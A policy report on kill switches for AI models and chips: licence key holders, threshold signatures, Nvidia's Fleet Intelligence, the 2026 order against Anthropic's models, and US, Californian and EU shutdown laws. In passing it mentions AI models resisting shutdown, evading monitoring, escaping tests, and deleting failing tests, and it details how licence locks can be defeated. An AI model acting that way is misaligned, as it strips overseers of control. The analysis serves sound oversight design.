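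The ratings below are rough judgements, since nobody yet licenses AI chips in this way.

| Holder | What it knows | Time to refuse | Conflict of interest | Scope for abuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip maker | Chip identities, first buyers | Minutes | Wants to keep selling | Any customer in the world |
| Model's developer | What the model can do | Minutes | Wants fees, competes with other developers | Only its own model, if the lock is on the weights |
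| Machine's owner | Where the machines are and who uses them | Minutes | May be the one breaking the rules | Only its own machines |
| National regulator | Export records, inspections, intelligence | Hours to days | Trade disputes, domestic politics | Any machine it licenses, including foreign ones |
| Several states | Whatever they agree to share | Days to weeks | Rival aims | Small, if no state can stop machines alone |

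The developer is the natural holder of the keys to a lock on a model's weights. It could still threaten to switch off a hospital's model if the hospital rejected a price rise, so the lease should specify when the developer may refuse permission. A developer with the keys to chips would be much more dangerous, because it could also stop its competitors' models.

In Castro's example, the Indian company is both the owner and the one breaking the rules. An owner's key is useful when the threat comes from somebody else, such as a thief or the landlord of a rented data centre. FlexHEG could support an owner's key, because Petrie and colleagues would let anyone from the chip's owner to a group of states set its rules.

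A regulator can inspect sites and see intelligence reports that companies can't. Petrie suggests it could also ask applicants who they are, where the chips are and what they will use them for. However, a government that can stop foreign machines might do so over a dispute that has nothing to do with AI.

A body representing several states would be harder for one government to abuse, but Petrie and colleagues think it would be extremely difficult to find or create one that every major power trusted. They suggest that flexHEG could require several states' approval only for certain actions, such as large new training runs. That would leave most computing outside the body's control.

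### Why chip makers should not decide

Petrie leaves open who should decide, but says it should probably not be the chip maker because of a potential conflict of interest. His example is a maker that wants to avoid the bad publicity of denying licences. A chip maker might also fear losing sales.

Senate testimony by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, supports Castro's concern. On 3 December 2026, Huang told a committee that he believed people were smuggling computers containing Nvidia's chips, as Mollman reported in *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (2026). He maintained that Nvidia had complied with export controls. According to Alabama Public Radio's *Alabama Senator Britt takes part in pointed questioning of Jensen Huang* (2026), he said it was difficult, if not impossible, to tell exactly where the chips end up, and that "knowing our customers' customers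 is harder to do". A maker might therefore never notice the resale in Castro's example.

Huang also told the senators that cutting ties with China would immediately concede 40–60% of the world to it. A company that believes this has a reason to accept a weak explanation from a good customer, though his testimony doesn't show that Nvidia would license a smuggler. KIOS's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang testifies to Senate committee* (2026) reports that Brian Mast, who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, said Nvidia probably had the controls of a video game chip company.

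Conflicts can be personal too. Huang said he had not told his board about a relationship with a former executive of Megaspeed, a customer under investigation for smuggling. He denies that the relationship compromised national security. Any organisation that holds a key should require a second person's approval, so that an executive with personal ties can't decide alone who gets a licence.

Governments can also put pressure on a chipmaker. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned on 12 November, and the board reinstated him 11 days later after President Trump lobbied for him, according to WXXI News' *Lawmakers describe 'willful blindness' by Nvidia's Huang about national security* (2026). Huang denies that Trump pressured the board. But he told the Senate that the US government sets policy and Nvidia's responsibility is to "comply fully", according to Global Times' *Nvidia CEO says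 company's responsibility is to 'comply fully' with US policy* (2026). A foreign customer should therefore assume that the US government could decide how Nvidia used a key.

Giving a national regulator sole control wouldn't solve everything either. Senator Elizabeth Warren accused Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang of putting national security at risk for profit and asked why the government had let him (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*).

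### Counting signatures

Petrie suggests that several regulators could sign each licence, or that a chip could accept signatures from a fraction of them, such as two-thirds. If k of n key holders must sign for a machine to keep running, any n − k + 1 of them can stop it by refusing, because only k − 1 are then left to sign.

If a machine needs signatures from k of its n key holders to keep running, any n − k + 1 holders can stop it by refusing to sign. Under a 2-of-3 rule, two holders must refuse, so no holder can stop the machine alone. Under a 5-of-5 rule, any one holder can stop it. Petrie's two-thirds rule with nine regulators requires six signatures, so any four regulators can stop the machine.

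In a dead-man's switch, signatures keep the machine running, so requiring more of them makes it easier to stop. This is the reverse of a missile launch that needs two officers to turn their keys, where requiring more keys makes launching harder.

Lost keys have the same effect as refusals, so n − k + 1 lost keys will eventually disable every machine. A thief needs k keys to sign licences without the holders' consent. For illustration, the table uses a 1% chance each year that a given key is lost and a separate 1% chance that it is stolen.

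| Rule | Refusals or lost keys that stop the machines | Stolen keys that defeat the switch | Yearly chance of losing too many | Yearly chance of a successful theft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 |
| 1 of 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 50 |
| 2 of 3 | 2 | 2 | 1 in 3,400 | 1 in 3,400 |
| 3 of 5 | 3 | 3 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 5 of 5 | 1 | 5 | 1 in 20 | 1 in 10 billion |

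The 5-of-5 rule protects very well against theft, but it is five times as likely as a single key to leave every machine without licences. It is also vulnerable to outages. If each holder's server is down 1% of the time, at least one of the five is down 4.9% of the time, and no chip can renew until it recovers. A 3-of-5 rule does well in both columns. These figures depend on the holders failing independently, but five regulators that bought the same key-storage device could all lose their keys to the same flaw.

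Each licence names one device, so a holder can refuse to sign for a rival's chips while signing for its own. Under a 5-of-5 rule, where every holder must sign, the rival can retaliate by refusing too, which might deter misuse or might end with everybody's chips switched off. Under a 3-of-5 rule, where any three signatures are enough, three allied states can stop the other two states' chips, and those two can't retaliate. States that negotiate such a rule will therefore care as much about who the other holders are as about the number of signatures required.

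### Splitting one key

A chip can enforce a 2-of-3 rule by storing three public keys and counting the valid signatures on each licence. On a chip with 10,000 security blocks, every block would have to do this extra checking.

The holders can avoid that by splitting one private key so that their contributions combine into a single ordinary signature. In the toy version of RSA described earlier, the private key was 7 and the signature on the message 4 was 16. Suppose one holder has 3 and another has 4, which add up to 7. The first computes 4<sup>3</sup> mod 33 = 31, and the second computes 4<sup>4</sup> mod 33 = 25. Anyone can then multiply the results:

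31 × 25 mod 33 = 16

The chip receives the same signature as before and needs no information about the two holders who made it. Neither holder could have produced it alone. This is a 2-of-2 rule, and a 2-of-3 rule needs a more elaborate split.

A party that creates the key and then divides it could keep a copy. The holders should therefore generate their shares together, using a method that never puts the whole key in one place.

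### Limiting the damage from a lost or stolen key

Giving each batch of chips its own key limits how many chips one mistake affects. A thief who steals a key shared by a million chips can unlock them all, but if the maker divides the chips into 100 batches of 10,000, one stolen key unlocks at most 10,000.

If a smuggler's 10,000 chips come at random from all 100 batches, a stolen key to one batch unlocks only about 100 of them. If they all came from that batch in one shipment, the key unlocks every one. Makers should therefore mix batches before shipping large orders.

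Splitting the million chips into batches, each with its own key, doesn't reduce the average loss. If each key has a 1% chance of being lost each year, an authoriser loses licensing control of an average of 10,000 chips a year, whether it has one key or 100. With 100 keys, it has a 63% chance of losing at least one each year, but each loss affects only 10,000 chips instead of the full million. Combining batches with a 2-of-3 rule cuts the yearly chance of any batch losing its licences to about 3%.

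The batch keys must also be kept in different places, or a thief could steal them all in one burglary. The requirement for published weights was that an opponent could unlock fewer than 1,000 chips, so a fleet of a million chips would need at least 1,002 batches. With five holders for each batch, there would be more than 5,000 private keys to protect.

How well a chip recovers from a lost key depends on where it stores the public key. Security blocks have the public key wired in permanently, so if the authoriser loses the matching private key, the chips stop for good when their last licences run out. A backup copy of the private key in another vault prevents this, but also gives thieves a second target, as in the 1-of-2 row of the table.

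Shared control of licences offers little protection if one company can sign firmware alone, because new firmware can remove the licence check. The group that approves licences should therefore also approve firmware, even though this would delay urgent security fixes.

Control of firmware updates can also work as a kill switch. For example, Petrie and colleagues suggest that a flexHEG guarantee processor could block its chip unless it installs a firmware update every three months. Anyone who could withhold those updates could stop every such chip within three months, even if someone else issued the licences.

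### Nvidia's case against any switch

Nvidia objected to built-in kill switches in August 2025 in *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*. It said its chips are in CT scanners, air-traffic radar and self-driving cars, and that a kill switch built into them would be "a gift to hackers". It also said a switch would create a single point of failure, contrary to the security principle of layering protections.

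A 3-of-5 rule removes the single key holder but not a flaw shared by every chip's licence circuit, so Nvidia's objection has force. Still, a dead-man's switch gives hackers less power than Nvidia implies. Hackers who stole the signing keys could run chips without permission, but they couldn't stop anyone else's. To shut down a hospital's scanners, they would have to disable the authoriser's servers or corrupt its list of approved machines, and keep the disruption going until the hospital's licences expired. They also couldn't destroy the scanners if the chips had the tamper response that Petrie and colleagues propose, because nobody can trigger it remotely.

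Nvidia also compares kill switches to the Clipper Chip, an encryption chip that the US National Security Agency introduced in 1993. The government was to hold keys to decrypt users' messages. Researchers found serious flaws, and Nvidia says government access undermined confidence in the system. The comparison is a fair warning about shared control, because the government had planned to split each chip's key between two of its own agencies, which did little to reassure people who distrusted the government.

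Nvidia compares a kill switch to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the parking brake. Part of the objection is to secrecy, and open designs address that well because buyers can examine a published licence check and decide whether to accept it. Nvidia already sells virtual GPU licences that restrict a customer's work when they lapse.

Nvidia objects to hardware "beyond user control", and no design can meet that objection, because a switch meant to stop the operator has to be beyond the operator's control. Buyers may reasonably refuse such a chip while they have alternatives, so a government that wants the switch has to decide whether to pay them, persuade them or leave them no choice.

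### Fleet Intelligence stops short of a switch

Nvidia prefers software that reports on chips without controlling them. It first described such a service in 2025, as an optional program that customers install themselves. The program sends readings from their GPUs to Nvidia's cloud but can't change how the GPUs work.

Jacobs pointed out in *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide* that Nvidia could see chips where they weren't allowed but couldn't deactivate them. Operators could also decline to take part, so Jacobs thought the software would probably do little to stop smuggling.

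The service became generally available in 2026 as Fleet Intelligence. Nvidia's technical post explains how it checks a GPU's integrity:

1. The program collects measurements of the GPU's configuration, signed with certificates on the device.
2. It sends them to Nvidia's attestation service.
3. The service compares them with the expected values and returns a pass or a fail.
4. The customer sees the result on a dashboard.

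The checks run daily or on demand. A kill switch would need a fifth step in which the GPU waited for a passing result before continuing. Fleet Intelligence has no such step, so an operator can uninstall the program and keep computing. Integrity checks work only on Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips, not on the older Hopper generation.

On 30 November 2026, three days before Huang's Senate appearance, Nvidia announced that it would require "neoclouds" (companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States to use Fleet Intelligence. Nvidia said the tool lets customers verify the identity and location of their chips for audits by the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US export-control agency. Fleet Intelligence already covered more than 100,000 data centre GPUs. Nvidia would also continue to check customers' sites after delivery.

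Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) noted that Nvidia had given no start date or list of chips, and that nobody outside the company had checked its figures. According to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*, Nvidia had disclosed no penalty for failing to comply. Nvidia could refuse to sell more chips to customers who don't comply, which would worry a growing business but not a smuggler who already has enough.

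Location checks also have limits. Voltgrid News relays an estimate from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology that timing signals between a chip and trusted servers can locate the chip to within about 20 miles at best. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so 20 miles adds roughly a third of a millisecond to a round trip. This method can distinguish Singapore from Shanghai, but not two neighbouring data centres, and it doesn't show who is using the chip over the internet.

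Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence already does much of the routine work of a licensing service. It identifies individual chips, checks many of them every day and will soon be compulsory for some customers. Turning it into a kill switch would require new firmware, and someone other than Nvidia should decide which chips pass.

### Fear of a foreign off switch

Castro predicted that even close allies would resent a US power to shut down their computers. He noted that the US government had itself worried that China might remotely disable port cranes and connected vehicles in the United States. He also argued that chip locks would raise costs and make American products less competitive without adding value for customers.

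That last claim looks weaker since November 2026, when BIS tightened its rules on exporting advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil. Customers there might value a lock if it helped them get approval. Richard Rudometkin of International Computer Concepts, a supplier with a hub in Malaysia, said his company would adopt Fleet Intelligence for that reason (Martin, 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*). But he was willing to accept monitoring, which is a much smaller concession than a kill switch. He also feared that the export rules would end up "vilifying an entire region", since honest customers who had already passed background checks now faced more of them.

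China was suspicious of Nvidia's chips before any of them had a licence lock. In July 2025 its internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged backdoor risks in the H20, a chip designed for the Chinese market. In a statement to Reuters, repeated by Wccftech, Nvidia denied that it or any remote actor can disable its GPUs. Outsiders can't easily confirm the denial because much of the chips' design is secret.

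An openly designed lock might therefore be easier to trust than a chip with a secret design whose maker says it has no lock. Chinese inspectors would still want to rule out a second, hidden switch, so they would have to examine far more than the licence circuit. Castro expects China to rely increasingly on its own chips anyway, and a compulsory American lock would give it another reason to do so.

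Importing countries that are friendly to the United States have similar fears. *'Kill switch'* (Sharma, 2026), an Indian newspaper column, warns that export rules could oblige a manufacturer to switch off chips in an active defence system. Sharma acknowledges that there is no widely documented case of Nvidia, AMD or Intel admitting to remotely disabling customers' chips over export controls. He says makers can shut chips down through telemetry, the readings that chips report about themselves, but then explains that a separate control has to act on those readings. Nvidia says that Fleet Intelligence collects the readings but does not include such a control.

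Some governments that import GPUs want more oversight of the trade. Malaysia's trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, urged Nvidia to disclose which companies buy its GPUs, to help prevent unauthorised re-exports, according to *NVIDIA Expands Export Control Measures With Hardware Tracking For Non-US Neocloud Providers*. He might therefore accept a lock if Malaysia held one of the keys.

Suppose the United States, India and a third country acceptable to both each hold a key to the chips in Castro's example, and a licence needs two of the three keys. If the United States refuses licences because of a tariff dispute, India and the third country can keep the chips running. If the United States has good evidence that the Indian company resold the chips, it can persuade the third country to refuse as well, and the chips stop even if India objects. The third country has the deciding vote when the United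 States and India disagree, so both will put pressure on it.

RAND's "fixed set" proposal avoids the question of who holds the keys. As Castro describes it, each chip could communicate only with a set of approved chips, or only in groups below a maximum size. He considers this much less controversial than licensing. If the factory fixed the restriction permanently, it would not need renewing and nobody could use it to shut down a foreign data centre, but nobody could withdraw permission either. The restriction would limit the size of a cluster without providing a kill switch.

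### Keys for the leased model and the published weights

The developer of the leased model has to be able to stop the service within an hour, so every licence should require its signature. Because licences last 55 minutes, renewal has to be automatic. Two members of staff should have to approve removing a customer from the approved list, and the lease should let the customer challenge a removal. Losing the signing key would interrupt the service, but the developer would still have the original model and could send a new encrypted copy. Theft of the key would be more serious, because an operator who could sign its own licences would no longer depend on the developer.

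For the published weights, a 3-of-5 rule among regulators from different countries would suit the seven-day deadline, provided the regulators could agree on a refusal quickly enough. The chip maker would deliver the licences but could not sign them or release new firmware alone. Each batch would contain fewer than 1,000 chips.

Five governments may take years to agree on such a scheme. One country could start alone, but handing over some of its private keys later would be unlikely to reassure foreign buyers, because it could have kept copies. The new holders would need to generate their own keys, which wouldn't work with chips whose public keys are permanently wired in. Anyone who hopes to share control later should therefore choose hardware that allows its public keys to be replaced, and require several signatures for each replacement.

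## What laws and orders have required

In June 2026 a US government order led Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, to turn off two of them for every customer. Anthropic did this through its control of its own service. Most proposed kill-switch laws rely on the same kind of control, and few would stop a copy running on hardware the developer doesn't control.

### The order to Anthropic

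Anthropic received a US government order at 5.21 p.m. Eastern time on 12 June, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). The order required the company to suspend access to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including those on its staff. Anthropic announced the same day that it was disabling both models for everyone. Its other models stayed available.

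The order's legal basis was export control. It cited national security authorities, though Anthropic's statement doesn't name a statute. The Indian Express' *Why US has barred foreigners from accessing Anthropic’s Mythos and Fable* notes that export controls usually restrict physical goods such as advanced chips. But US rules also cover "deemed exports", which means giving a foreigner inside the country access to controlled technology. The order could therefore apply to a foreign engineer in San Francisco as well as a customer in Delhi. National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls this the first known use of US export controls to regulate a particular frontier AI model.

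Anthropic said only that it had to disable the models for everyone "to ensure compliance", but an example shows the difficulty of blocking only foreign nationals. Suppose an American firm has built Fable 5 into a tool used by 1,000 staff, 50 of whom are foreign nationals. The tool sends every request through the firm's single account, and automated programs generate some of the requests. Anthropic can block the whole firm, but it can't tell which requests come from the 50 foreign nationals. Blocking foreign internet addresses wouldn't help, because the order also covered foreigners living in the United States.

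The government's letter gave no details of the danger. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a jailbreak, a way of getting round the model's safeguards, but said it had received only verbal evidence of one. Anthropic said the technique amounted to asking Fable 5 to read a particular set of code and fix the flaws, and that it had exposed a few minor, already known vulnerabilities that other public models could also find. Anthropic had an interest in playing down the problem, but the government didn't publish its own case for outsiders to compare.

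The commerce department lifted the controls after negotiating with Anthropic. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, wrote that his department had worked with the company for two weeks "to analyze and approve Fable 5" (Republic World, *US Lifts Export Controls On Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, Mythos 5*). Access to the models began to return on 1 July, 19 days after the order (Stanciuc, 2026, *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*). Anthropic still hadn't learned why the government had imposed the controls, according to Zafar (2026) in *Anthropic Restores Claude Mythos and Fable Access*.

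The shutdown was quick because Anthropic hosted the models and chose to obey the order. The same order would not have stopped a thief from running a stolen copy, and it might not have stopped a copy on a Pentagon network that Anthropic couldn't reach.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, would give the government a specific power to order such a shutdown. Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced it on 23 July.

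It would apply to AI systems whose development used computing power worth more than $100 million at market prices. It would cover companies that operate such a system, offer it to others through a hosted or similar service, and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. Personal, academic and non-commercial uses would be exempt.

The bill would require a covered company to be able to stop the model from processing requests, cut off its users, suspend particular accounts and shut the model down completely. The Department of Homeland Security would write the detailed rules within 90 days of the bill becoming law. It would also have to consider milder measures, such as slowing the model, disabling one capability or moving a dependent service to an earlier version.

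The secretary of homeland security could order a shutdown after consulting the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence, and determining that a "covered incident" had occurred. Covered incidents are loss of control, interference with a shutdown instruction, concealment from a monitoring or shutdown system, and unintended behaviour by the model that kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million of economic damage.

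The power therefore applies only after an incident has happened. Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026) describes the power more broadly than the bill's text does, as applying to a system that "can cause catastrophic harm". The evidence that Anthropic described in June might not have met the bill's test.

The definition of loss of control is broad enough to include any case in which a model, outside structured testing, pursues a goal that its developer or operator didn't intend. A coding assistant that deletes a failing test instead of fixing the bug could arguably qualify. The main protection against an excessive order is that it must be proportionate to the incident.

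The exception for testing could also be read in conflicting ways. TechRepublic's *House Lawmakers Propose Mandatory Kill Switches for Frontier AI Systems* (2026) reports that lawmakers supported the bill by citing a breach of the AI company Hugging Face by OpenAI's models, which the article describes as a testing scare. The bill defines red-teaming as structured testing in a controlled environment. A lawyer could argue that the exception stops applying once a model escapes, or that the model is still taking part in a structured test. Congress should say in the bill that an escape counts as an incident.

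The bill requires a company to obey an order "as soon as practicable" but sets no deadline in hours. The longer delay may come before the order, because a company has 15 days to report an incident after learning of it. If officials first heard of the danger through that report, even a switch that worked in one minute could be used two weeks after the company learned of the incident.

A company would have 48 hours to ask the secretary to reconsider, but the order would stay in force. The secretary would have five days to decide, and silence would count as a refusal. The company could also go to a federal appeals court within 60 days of the order. The bill sets no end date for an order and doesn't require the secretary to lift it once the danger has passed.

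Disobeying an order could cost a company up to $20 million a day, and other violations up to $2 million. At the maximum rate, a company that barely met the revenue threshold would owe a year's revenue from the model after 25 days of disobedience.

### Where the bill's reach ends

Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* says that the company would carry out the order and that Homeland Security would get no direct access to the company's servers. The bill could apply to a copy of a model outside the developer's control if another large company hosted it for customers, because that company might also be covered. The bill would not cover a business that ran a copy only for its own staff, or a developer that published a model's weights without hosting the model.

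Read literally, the bill could require a developer that did both to stop copies that other people have already downloaded, which the developer has no means of doing. Homeland Security would have to consider how developers release weights when it updated the bill's definitions, so it could exclude those copies.

The bill doesn't mention licences, TEEs or security blocks. But a developer that leased its model to run in a customer's data centre might still need a built-in switch to comply, because refusing a licence could be its only way to stop the model there. The bill covers such a lease only if the lease counts as "a hosted service, or other similar mechanism", and Congress would do well to clarify whether it does, too.

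### The other bills in Congress

Senator John Kennedy's AI Emergency Button Act would, by his description, require anyone selling an advanced AI model in the United States to give it a kill switch. The company would decide when to use it. On 16 September 2026, Kennedy asked the Senate to pass the bill by unanimous consent, which is fast but can be blocked by any one senator. Rand Paul objected and proposed a committee to study the risks first (Anews, *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks*, 2026).

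Kennedy's bill might require new technology, depending on what counts as selling a model. A company that sells access to a model on its own servers probably has a switch already, but a company that sells copies for customers to run would need to build one in. Even then, the power would be of little use against a company that refused to use its switch.

Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the Frontier Act in the House in July. It would go further in one respect, by letting the commerce secretary suspend or restrict a company's AI development if the company's actions presented an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). The government could therefore act before an incident. But an order telling a developer to stop developing a model wouldn't affect somebody else running a finished copy.

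The Chip Security Act, which Senator Tom Cotton introduced in May 2025, differs in that it applies to hardware. As introduced, it would require advanced chips to have a way of verifying their location before export, and would require exporters to report chips that had been diverted or tampered with. These requirements would cover chips that other people hold, but they would only provide information, much as Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence does, and would not stop a chip from running.

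Cotton's bill also asks the government to study other mechanisms, including ways to change how illegally acquired chips function. An expiring licence would be one way to do this. Although location verification alone isn't a kill switch, the bill could lead to one later.

None of the 2026 bills appears to have become law by 18 November, when the California governor's office said the federal government had failed to create any meaningful AI oversight. Any bill from this Congress that isn't law when the session ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse and need to be reintroduced.

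### California's three attempts

In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers of certain powerful models to be able to carry out a "full shutdown" promptly. The final text defined this as stopping the model's training and stopping any copies or modified versions that the developer controlled, so the duty would not have covered a copy on a stranger's machine.

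SB 1047 would also have required companies that rent out large computing clusters to be able to shut down the machines a customer was using to train or run a model. These companies could have stopped some copies that the developer couldn't, without any change to the chips, because they can turn off their own servers. The rule wouldn't have applied to copies running on servers the customer owned.

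OpenAI, Meta, Google and Hugging Face publicly opposed the bill. *California Needs AI Law to Protect from 'Irreversible Harms'* (Jackson, 2025) reports that critics called some of its requirements technically infeasible. Infeasibility would be a strong objection to a duty to recall published weights, but a much weaker one to the final text's duty to stop copies under the developer's control. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, objecting mainly that it singled out models by their cost and size instead of by how risky their use was.

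Newsom returned to the idea on 18 September 2026, when he signed an executive order on AI safety. Officials and outside experts had until 16 November to recommend changes to the law, according to CBS News' *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation*. The order didn't require any company to install a kill switch. Newsom acknowledged that the term "means a lot of things, depending on who you talk to", The Tribune's *California Governor issues Executive Order to hasten AI safeguards and “kill-switch” framework* reported.

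Random Lengths News' *Newsom Orders AI Oversight, Advances AI “Kill Switch”* (2026) explains that the experts' list included a switch whose effectiveness an independent organisation would continually verify. Such verification is useful, but its reliability depends on the auditor. Rif Saurous, who works at the AI evaluation group METR, told California senators that auditors are under "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with AI companies. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* reports that the experts also recommended that the state consider assigning auditors to companies itself.

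The resulting report proposes letting the state order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. CalMatters says the power would apply when companies refuse to contain a system that has gone wrong. *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) adds that companies would need independently verified plans for containing risks and shutting down their models.

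To order an emergency shutdown, officials would need compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophic threat or a serious risk of losing human control, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*. The order would take effect at once, but the developer could ask a court to suspend it. Officials would have to use the least restrictive measure that removed the threat, withdraw the order when the danger passed and investigate afterwards.

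The report's proposal is better designed than the AI Kill Switch Act in several ways. California could act before anyone was hurt, but it would need stronger evidence, and its orders would have to end. The proposal would also cut California's deadline for reporting critical safety incidents from 15 days to 48 hours. However, a court's power to suspend an order helps only if the court can act quickly, and a judge would have little time to understand a complicated technical dispute.

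The recommendations aren't binding, and California had no such shutdown power when the report came out. Legislators could introduce new bills from 7 December. Newsom is about to leave office, so his successor, Xavier Becerra, will probably decide whether to sign any bills that pass.

A California order could bind a company that does business in the state. It would have no effect on an overseas operator running its own copy of the model on its own servers, unless the developer had built in a kill switch before handing the model over.

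### Two kinds of stop in the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, is the only one of these measures to have put a stop function into law. Article 14 covers "high-risk" systems, which include many of those used in hiring, credit decisions and medical devices. Their makers must design them so that a person overseeing the system can bring it to a halt in a safe state with a "stop" button or similar procedure. This duty does not apply yet.

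The stop button required by Article 14 works even on hardware outside the developer's control, because it is part of the system. But the person who presses it works for the operator. A hospital could use it to stop a diagnostic system that was giving dangerous advice, but if the hospital wanted to carry on, the button would not let the developer or a regulator intervene. The dead-man's switches described earlier are meant to stop a system even when its operator wants to keep it running. A supplier could therefore meet Article 14 without providing any protection against a hostile operator.

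Under Article 93, the European Commission can ask the provider of a general-purpose model, which can do many different tasks, to restrict the model's availability, withdraw it from the market or recall it. The Commission can also require safety measures if an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk. These powers became enforceable in August 2026. A provider that ignores the Commission risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and can challenge the fine in the EU's courts.

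The Commission may hold discussions with a provider before making a request, and Article 93 sets no deadline in hours. This process suits a model with a serious but stable flaw, but it would be too slow for one that was already breaking into computers.

Recalling a model differs from recalling a car, which its owner has to bring to a garage, because a model's operator can keep a copy while claiming to have deleted it. A provider that hosts its model can comply with a recall order by turning the model off. If customers hold the weights, the provider needs their cooperation or a switch built in from the start.

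### What each measure would reach

| Measure | Status in December 2026 | Who could stop the model | A copy on hardware the developer doesn't control |
|---|---|---|---|
| US order to Anthropic | Commerce lifted it; access returned after 19 days | Commerce Department, through Anthropic | No |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Lapses on 3 January 2027 unless enacted | Homeland Security, through the company | Only through another covered host or a built-in switch |
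| AI Emergency Button Act | Paul blocked the fast route; lapses on the same date unless enacted | The company | Only with a built-in switch |
| SB 1047 | Newsom vetoed it in 2024 | The developer or a large cluster's operator | Only on rented clusters |
| Newsom's order and the experts' report | The order set up a review; the report isn't binding | State officials, through the company | Only with a built-in switch |
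| Chip Security Act | Lapses on 3 January 2027 unless enacted | Nobody | It would verify the chip's location but not stop it |
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | Law, but the duty doesn't apply yet | The operator's own staff | Yes, if the operator wants to stop |
| EU AI Act, Article 93 | In force | European Commission, through the provider | Only with the operator's cooperation or a built-in switch |

No measure in the table expressly requires a switch that works against an unwilling operator. A law requiring one would have to apply before the model or chip left the supplier, because a later order can't add the switch. For published weights, the law would have to put that duty on chip makers, which no bill in the table would do.

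### The case for emergency powers

A company may be slow to turn off a profitable model, especially if its competitors keep theirs running. It may also believe it can fix the problem without a shutdown. The model could harm people who never bought the product, so there is a good argument for letting someone other than the company decide.

Anthropic accepts part of this argument. It objected to the June order but said that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". The dispute was therefore more about how the government had used this power than whether it should have it at all.

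The June order also shows that the US government can force a shutdown without a kill-switch law. A new law would be most valuable for the limits it set, such as a defined trigger and a right of appeal. But the AI Kill Switch Act wouldn't restrict export controls, so officials could avoid its conditions by issuing another export order. Congress would need to prevent this for the safeguards to matter.

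### The case against them

A shutdown also stops useful work. Anthropic said the order it received amounted to recalling a model from hundreds of millions of people. The order covered only foreign nationals' access, but Anthropic's American customers lost the models too. National Law Review warned that businesses might have connected Fable 5 to internal tools without keeping track of which ones, particularly if their software automatically switched to the newest model.

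Senator Paul made a similar objection to Kennedy's bill, asking whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into software that analyses prescriptions. The AI Kill Switch Act's high thresholds would exclude most medical software makers, but a small company's product would still stop working if it depended on a covered model that was shut down.

A backup model can reduce the damage from a shutdown. In June, Anthropic's customers could switch to its older models, and the AI Kill Switch Act would have officials consider that option. Switching works only if the older model doesn't have the same fault and the customer has already tested it for the job.

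The risk of political use is harder to remove. In March 2026 the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk after the company insisted on limits to the military use of its models. Three months later, another part of the government restricted Anthropic's two newest models without saying why. This doesn't prove the order was retaliation, but the lack of an explanation left Anthropic and the public with no good way to rule it out.

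The AI Kill Switch Act requires the secretary of homeland security to consult two other officials, but all three serve the same president. The secretary would also decide the first appeal against the secretary's own order. California's proposal raises similar concerns. CalMatters notes that Newsom, who championed it while attacking Trump's record on AI, is widely expected to run for president.

Written reasons and a quick hearing before a judge would give better protection. An order should also expire after a few days unless a court extends it. Under that rule, the government could still have shut down Fable 5 on the evening of 12 June, but it would have had to show a judge its evidence within the week.

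For hardware that the developer doesn't control, a long enough licence can leave time for an appeal. A chip that renews a seven-day licence every day has about six days left after a refusal, so a company that petitioned immediately would have an answer under the AI Kill Switch Act's timetable before the chip stopped. The leased model in the worked requirement has 55-minute licences, which would expire before the petition was read. Its users would have to rely on a tested backup and on a court willing to hear the case after the model had stopped.
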